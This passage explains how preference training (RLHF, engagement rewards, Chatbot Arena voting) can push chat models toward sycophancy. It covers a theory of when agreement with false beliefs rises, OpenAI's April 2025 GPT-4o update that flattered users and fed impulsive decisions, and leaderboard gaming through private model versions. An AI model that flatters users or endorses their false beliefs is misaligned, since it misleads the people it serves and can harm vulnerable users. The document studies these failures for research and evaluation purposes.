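The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Suppose that 60% of the time, raters choose a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The best policy multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(0.4/β), which is 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 when β is 0.1.

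| Agreeing replies before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 7% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5% |

If the policy starts out agreeing half the time and β is 1, after training it agrees as often as raters prefer it to. With β at 0.1, it agrees almost always, even though raters chose the response that didn't agree 40% of the time. Going from 50% to 98% agreement requires a KL divergence of only 0.6, about the same as best-of-4 sampling, so a policy can change one habit almost completely while staying close to its starting point overall. The bottom row is somewhat reassuring, because a policy that hardly ever agrees with a false claim before training still seldom does so afterwards.

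Real training stops short of this optimum. At Anthropic's β of 0.001, the formula predicts that even very rare agreement would become certain, but this did not happen in the company's policies. The formula is a good guide to the direction of training but not to how far a run of ordinary length will go.

### When sycophancy rises

Shapira and colleagues use this optimum to work out when training makes a policy more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They give each reply the weight e^(r/β). Training makes agreement more common on a given prompt if and only if the starting policy's agreeing replies have a higher average weight than its correcting replies. The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting policy was split between agreeing and correcting, which is why the rows of the table differ so much.

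With gentle optimisation, the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores. Strong optimisation can reverse the result, because the weights then depend mostly on the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, score 5. The agreeing replies have the lower average, 0.5, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect sycophancy to fall. From an even start, the share of agreeing replies falls to 49% under gentle optimisation (β = 10) but rises to 85% under strong optimisation (β = 1).

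Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the raters. Across pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them, agreement gets the higher average score if the average log-odds of raters choosing it are positive. That may not hold even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. If they favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs and correction by 95 to 5 in a tenth, correction gets the higher average score. This step assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can closely reproduce the raters' choices. Actual reward models learn from limited data and generalise from one prompt to another, so they may score agreement higher on questions where no rater preferred it.

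The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to a set of questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made replies more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. This is partly expected, since selecting for a score favours replies that score well. But the gap was measured on replies that another model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted the results for replies written without such instructions. A model trained with proximal policy optimisation was also more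 sycophantic than the fine-tuned version it started from, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

In the same figures, the reward models scored correction higher on most questions, so preference training need not increase sycophancy overall. Whether it does depends on the balance between the two groups of questions and on how often the starting policy already agrees in each.

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

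λ = β log(average weight of agreeing replies / average weight of correcting replies)

or zero if correction already has the advantage. In the 60% example this comes to 0.4, exactly the gap that the raters' preference created, and the policy goes back to agreeing half the time. It goes no lower, because the penalty cancels only what training would have added. Among all policies that meet this condition, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary RLHF would have produced, so in theory the developer gives up as little as possible of what the training was for.

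Nobody has yet trained a policy with this exact penalty. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward makes best-of-N sampling less sycophantic. The harder part is detecting, during training, when the user believes something false and the reply endorses it, perhaps only by what it leaves out. The policy will learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as it does the reward model's.

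Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people tend to choose replies that match what they already believe. Anthropic collected its comparisons this way and OpenAI mostly did not. A controlled comparison of the two arrangements, with the same model and prompts, would test this fairly directly.

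### One reward for people who disagree

The work described so far assumes that raters differ only by chance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies raters who differ because of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and the task the rater had in mind, as when Anthropic combined choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness.

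A single reward model fitted to such data provably ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a given reply to another. Suppose a user asks whether to take a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage. Reply A simply recommends the fixed rate, B compares the two and then recommends one, and C compares them without a recommendation. The raters fall into three groups.

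| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 25% | B | C | A |
| 20% | B | A | C |

Of the raters, 55% prefer A to B, 75% prefer A to C, and all prefer B to C. Averaged over its two opponents, each response's share is 65% for A, 72.5% for B and 12.5% for C. The reward model gives B the highest score, so it wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A.

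B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But A would have the higher score if the dataset left out C, which no rater puts first, so the winner depends on which other replies the developers happened to include. Raters could also exploit this. If the 55% pretended to like B least, B's share would drop to 45% and A would win.

The theorem assumes that every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, that the data are unlimited and that the reward model can give each reply any score. In practice, developers sample replies from a policy, so common kinds of reply are compared with each other far more often than rare ones, and the reward model generalises from a few comparisons per prompt. Real scores therefore will not follow the Borda count exactly. But uneven sampling hardly weakens the objection, because it gives the developer's choice of which replies to compare even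 more influence over the ranking.

### Small and large stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they prefer information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, or something else. If most users come from wealthier families, most choose something else, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

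Suppose that 80% of students gain 1 point of welfare from the other material, while 20% gain 20 points from learning about the grant. Showing everyone the other material yields an average of 0.8 points and showing everyone the grant yields 4, yet the reward model scores the other material higher. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines this kind of shortfall using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the worst possible ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare the method delivers. In this example the ratio is 5.

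Comparisons do carry some information about stakes if people choose inconsistently when they care little. If each student follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the wealthier students choose the other material only 73% of the time, while the poorer ones practically always choose the grant. The other material's overall share falls from 80% to about 59%, so it still leads, but by less. If the grant were worth 200 points to each poor student, the ratio would be 50, but the share would still be 59% because those students were already choosing the grant practically every time. A guarantee about average welfare therefore needs some limit on how much more one person can have at stake than another.

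Real users probably stay within such a limit on some subjects but not others. Nobody has much at stake in the tone of a restaurant recommendation, but a few users may have a great deal at stake in medical, legal or financial questions, and preference datasets seldom record who they are. Fitting a reward to numerical ratings would recover average welfare only if everyone used the same scale.

### Alternatives to a single score

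Some proposals don't use a reward model's single ranking. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for a policy whose replies raters prefer at least half the time over any other policy's. In the mortgage example, that policy always gives reply A, whether or not C is in the dataset. This removes the dependence on irrelevant alternatives but not the problem of stakes, since most students still prefer the other material to the grant.

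Other methods represent the groups separately. A developer can fit a reward model to each group, then either train a policy for each or train one policy on a combination of the scores. Separate policies avoid the compromise, but the system has to know which group a user belongs to. The college chatbot could ask about family income, so that context would no longer be hidden. A combined score still requires someone to decide how much each group counts. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies groupwise guarantees, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) deals with the earlier step of learning from people whose choices differ.

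Siththaranjan and colleagues use one reward model but have it estimate a range of scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters disagree because of something missing from the model's input. When they tried this on Anthropic's data, without labels showing which comparisons were about helpfulness and which about harm, the model detected the conflict between the two. They then ranked replies by a cautious score that penalises a wide range. This made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, often by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The test measured the reward model's preferences. A policy trained on the cautious score might also learn to avoid any reply on which raters differ, including good answers to sensitive questions.

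## What deployed chat systems have shown

Deployed chat systems provide evidence that can't be obtained from paid raters, because users ask about their own problems and many come back for weeks. A model's habit that looks harmless in one reply may become obvious by the hundredth. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, enough for rare effects to become visible.

The causes of these effects are harder to identify, because developers often change several things in one update and people decide for themselves how much to use a product. A company can address this with an A/B test, a controlled experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions and compares what they do. Outsiders learn the result only if the company publishes it. The company also has to choose what to measure, and the easiest things to measure are votes, clicks and return visits.

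### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in a short note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed on 2 May by a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

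According to the longer account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published principles for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in more recent data.

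OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the honest reply leads by 0.7 points. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, even though the scores from both signals are unchanged.

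Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update.

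Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the update, which staff called HH, was one of a handful of candidates. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep them talking.

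OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss it, apparently before the release. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.

Users complained as soon as the update came out. That Sunday night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

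OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over problems such as sycophancy, hallucination or deception, even when A/B test results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which still measures what users like.

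### How much of the explanation OpenAI tested

OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests showed before release, but it is less sure what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and it said user feedback had probably amplified the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models, which would be the most informative experiment.

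The newspaper account is firmer. It says that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but it does not describe how they established this.

The model that OpenAI restored, a March version known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs signal first entered training with the April update, something other than that signal must have made GG sycophantic.

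It isn't clear whether OpenAI first used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in training with the April update. The short note describes the votes as part of how OpenAI generally teaches its models, while the longer account says that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used the votes as an additional reward, and thought it was risky to include them. OpenAI may have used the votes in another way before, such as to choose training examples, but it has not said so.

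The episode fits the conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies. ChatGPT users who rate replies with the thumbs buttons do both. But this was a single update that changed several things at once, so it doesn't test the conjecture.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that the newspaper had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. These cases show how serious the harm could be, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how many resulted from the way the model was trained.

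A/B tests can miss harm to a small share of users. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If the other 9,993 slightly prefer the more flattering version, that version will score higher on average, even if it harms the seven.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. Four employees said that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. On this evidence, the model that experts judged safer did less well on the measure HH had won on.

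### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has published results from controlled tests of whether users return. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' behavior in the app instead of asking people to compare pairs of replies. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking, or if the user did not press the button for a different reply.

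The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. The researchers used best-of-N sampling with four candidates for each reply. They randomly assigned new users, at least 10,000 per group, to a version with or without a reward model and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
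|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The figures in the last column have margins of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative changes, so if 10 users in 100 would have stayed anyway, a 30% improvement means that 13 stayed. The results are still strong evidence that selecting replies with a learned reward can change what people do weeks later, because the assignment was random and the outcome measured was users' behaviour.

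Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations also had the lowest user retention. Conversation length and retention are both meant to measure engagement, but a developer who tested only length would have chosen the worst model for retention. Perhaps a provocative reply easily gets one more message without making the user any happier, whereas users ask for a different reply when they are actually annoyed.

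Irvine and colleagues also had users' star ratings, 84% of which were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one trained to predict three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%. When almost all ratings are the maximum, the low ratings provide most of the information. OpenAI's longer account similarly notes that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong.

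Signals of this kind are easy to collect, and the company had tens of millions of examples. Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times larger added about 5. The gain had not levelled off at 24 million examples. These results come from the company that runs the app, and the paper is unfinished, with an "X" in place of some figures.

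### Why retention is not quality

Users may return because the last answer was good, or out of habit or loneliness. They may also leave because the answer solved their problem. Someone panicking about a presentation might get one useful piece of advice in a short conversation and never return, which would count as a poor result by Chai's measures of conversation length and retention.

Retention also depends on things other than what a reply says. When Irvine and colleagues delayed the same system's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

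Retention is a more defensible measure of quality for an entertainment app than for a general assistant. People who stop enjoying a game or a series usually stop coming back, but the heaviest users of a chatbot are not necessarily the ones it serves best. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study with 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them worse off, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a developer who treated their visits as a sign of quality would have been misled.

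The experiments on agreeable assistants showed the same conflict on a smaller scale. Participants were more eager to return to an assistant that made them less willing to repair a quarrel. The Chai study did not measure its users' well-being, so it can't show whether anything similar happened to them.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Public voting avoids some of these problems because voters choose between two replies and don't have to come back. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie.

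The site then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to whole models. Each model i has a strength π, and

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

If model A is twice as strong as model B, it should win two votes in three. If B is also twice as strong as model C, the formula predicts that A will beat C four times in five, even if voters have never compared the two. The site converts the strengths to an Elo-like scale. Unlike a simple win rate, this method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

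The leaderboard's ranking method works only if voters keep asking for roughly the same things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model good at Russian would gain from this shift unless the operators had already stopped showing it to voters. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, demand moved from one task to the other, and retiring one model halfway through changed the rank of all four. The paper also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing on the site, while the operators' code listed only 47 as retired.

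### Testing many versions and publishing one

The most serious criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is that Arena let developers enter unreleased models under false names, see their scores, and then release whichever version they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers who led the study work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena's operators dispute the study, but they also have a reputation to protect.

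A developer that tests many versions of a model and releases the winner is applying best-of-N selection to whole models, with public ratings in place of a reward model's scores. On average, the winner's score will overstate its quality, because the top version probably benefited from luck. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above its true level on average.

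Singh and colleagues showed how chance affects scores on the live site by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Two different release candidates of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena's *Our response* points out that the margins of error of the two identical models overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that a developer with several noisy scores can keep the highest.

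Arena had a better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated private testing, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one summary but about 50 points from 20 versions in the text. Arena objected that any such figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, or 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. It added that even this gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

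New votes remove the effect of luck, but testing 27 versions still means that the released model is the one the site's voters like best. Arena regards that as the purpose of a good benchmark. This is reasonable if voters' preferences match what other users need. But if voters reward length or flattery, private testing selects for those too, and further votes will confirm the choice.

The two sides also argued about how much of the site's data goes to open models, though their totals are close. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused its critics of reporting 8.8%. The paper's figures are 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights public, or 38.6% in total.

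### The Llama 4 version tuned for voters

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, which people could not download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also notes that the score differences between models were often marginal.

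In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could see what had won. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

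The episode shows that a developer can climb far up a preference leaderboard without releasing a better model to the public. It does not show that the experimental version was worse at other tasks, and Meta did not say how that version's training differed.

### What the operators changed

By September 2025, under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), LMArena marked a model's score as preliminary if the model had been tested anonymously and had not yet collected enough votes after release. LMArena had first proposed to do this only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. It had also started a public list of retired models.

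Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires developers whose models appear on the site shortly before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. This rule addresses the confusion over Llama 4.

Arena's policy still lets developers test several private versions and withdraw them, and only the developer receives the results. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of versions and publication of every score. Willison was disappointed that the operators' early replies did not address this point, because leaving scores unpublished hides how a developer's other attempts did and gives developers a reason to game the site.

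### Training on what users typed

Arena is a source of training data as well as a test. Under its 2026 policy, it shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures that differed only in the share of examples from Arena conversations. They then compared each resulting model with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, whose 500 prompts also come from Arena users, using GPT-4o to judge the replies.

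| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model overfitted, adapting to the test rather than improving in general. Some of the gain may be overfitting, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

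But MMLU is a poor test of that claim because it measures knowledge, and there is little reason to expect chat examples to improve knowledge. The model without Arena data was trained mostly on instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and code examples, so it may simply have had less training on the requests people type into a chatbot. A better test would have used chat requests from a source other than Arena.

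The operators objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would rise on the live leaderboard. The experiment also trained the model to imitate the conversations, without training a reward model on the votes. It is therefore evidence that realistic prompts and replies are useful, but it doesn't show what the votes would have added.

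### What developers disclose about the mix

Human preference is now one training signal among several. In the 2025 account of its training, OpenAI lists user approval alongside correctness, safety and compliance with written principles, and says that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. It does not give the weights or say what share of the judgements comes from people rather than other models. In its two accounts of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI does not say whether it kept using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal afterwards.

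Nvidia and Anthropic have described similar mixtures, and according to Lambert, many teams now use a language model to make some of the comparisons. Developers of the leading models no longer publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current assistant's behaviour comes from human preferences.

Arena no longer relies on votes alone. A 2026 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a score for agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) based on how often a model's commands fail, which a program can count without human votes.
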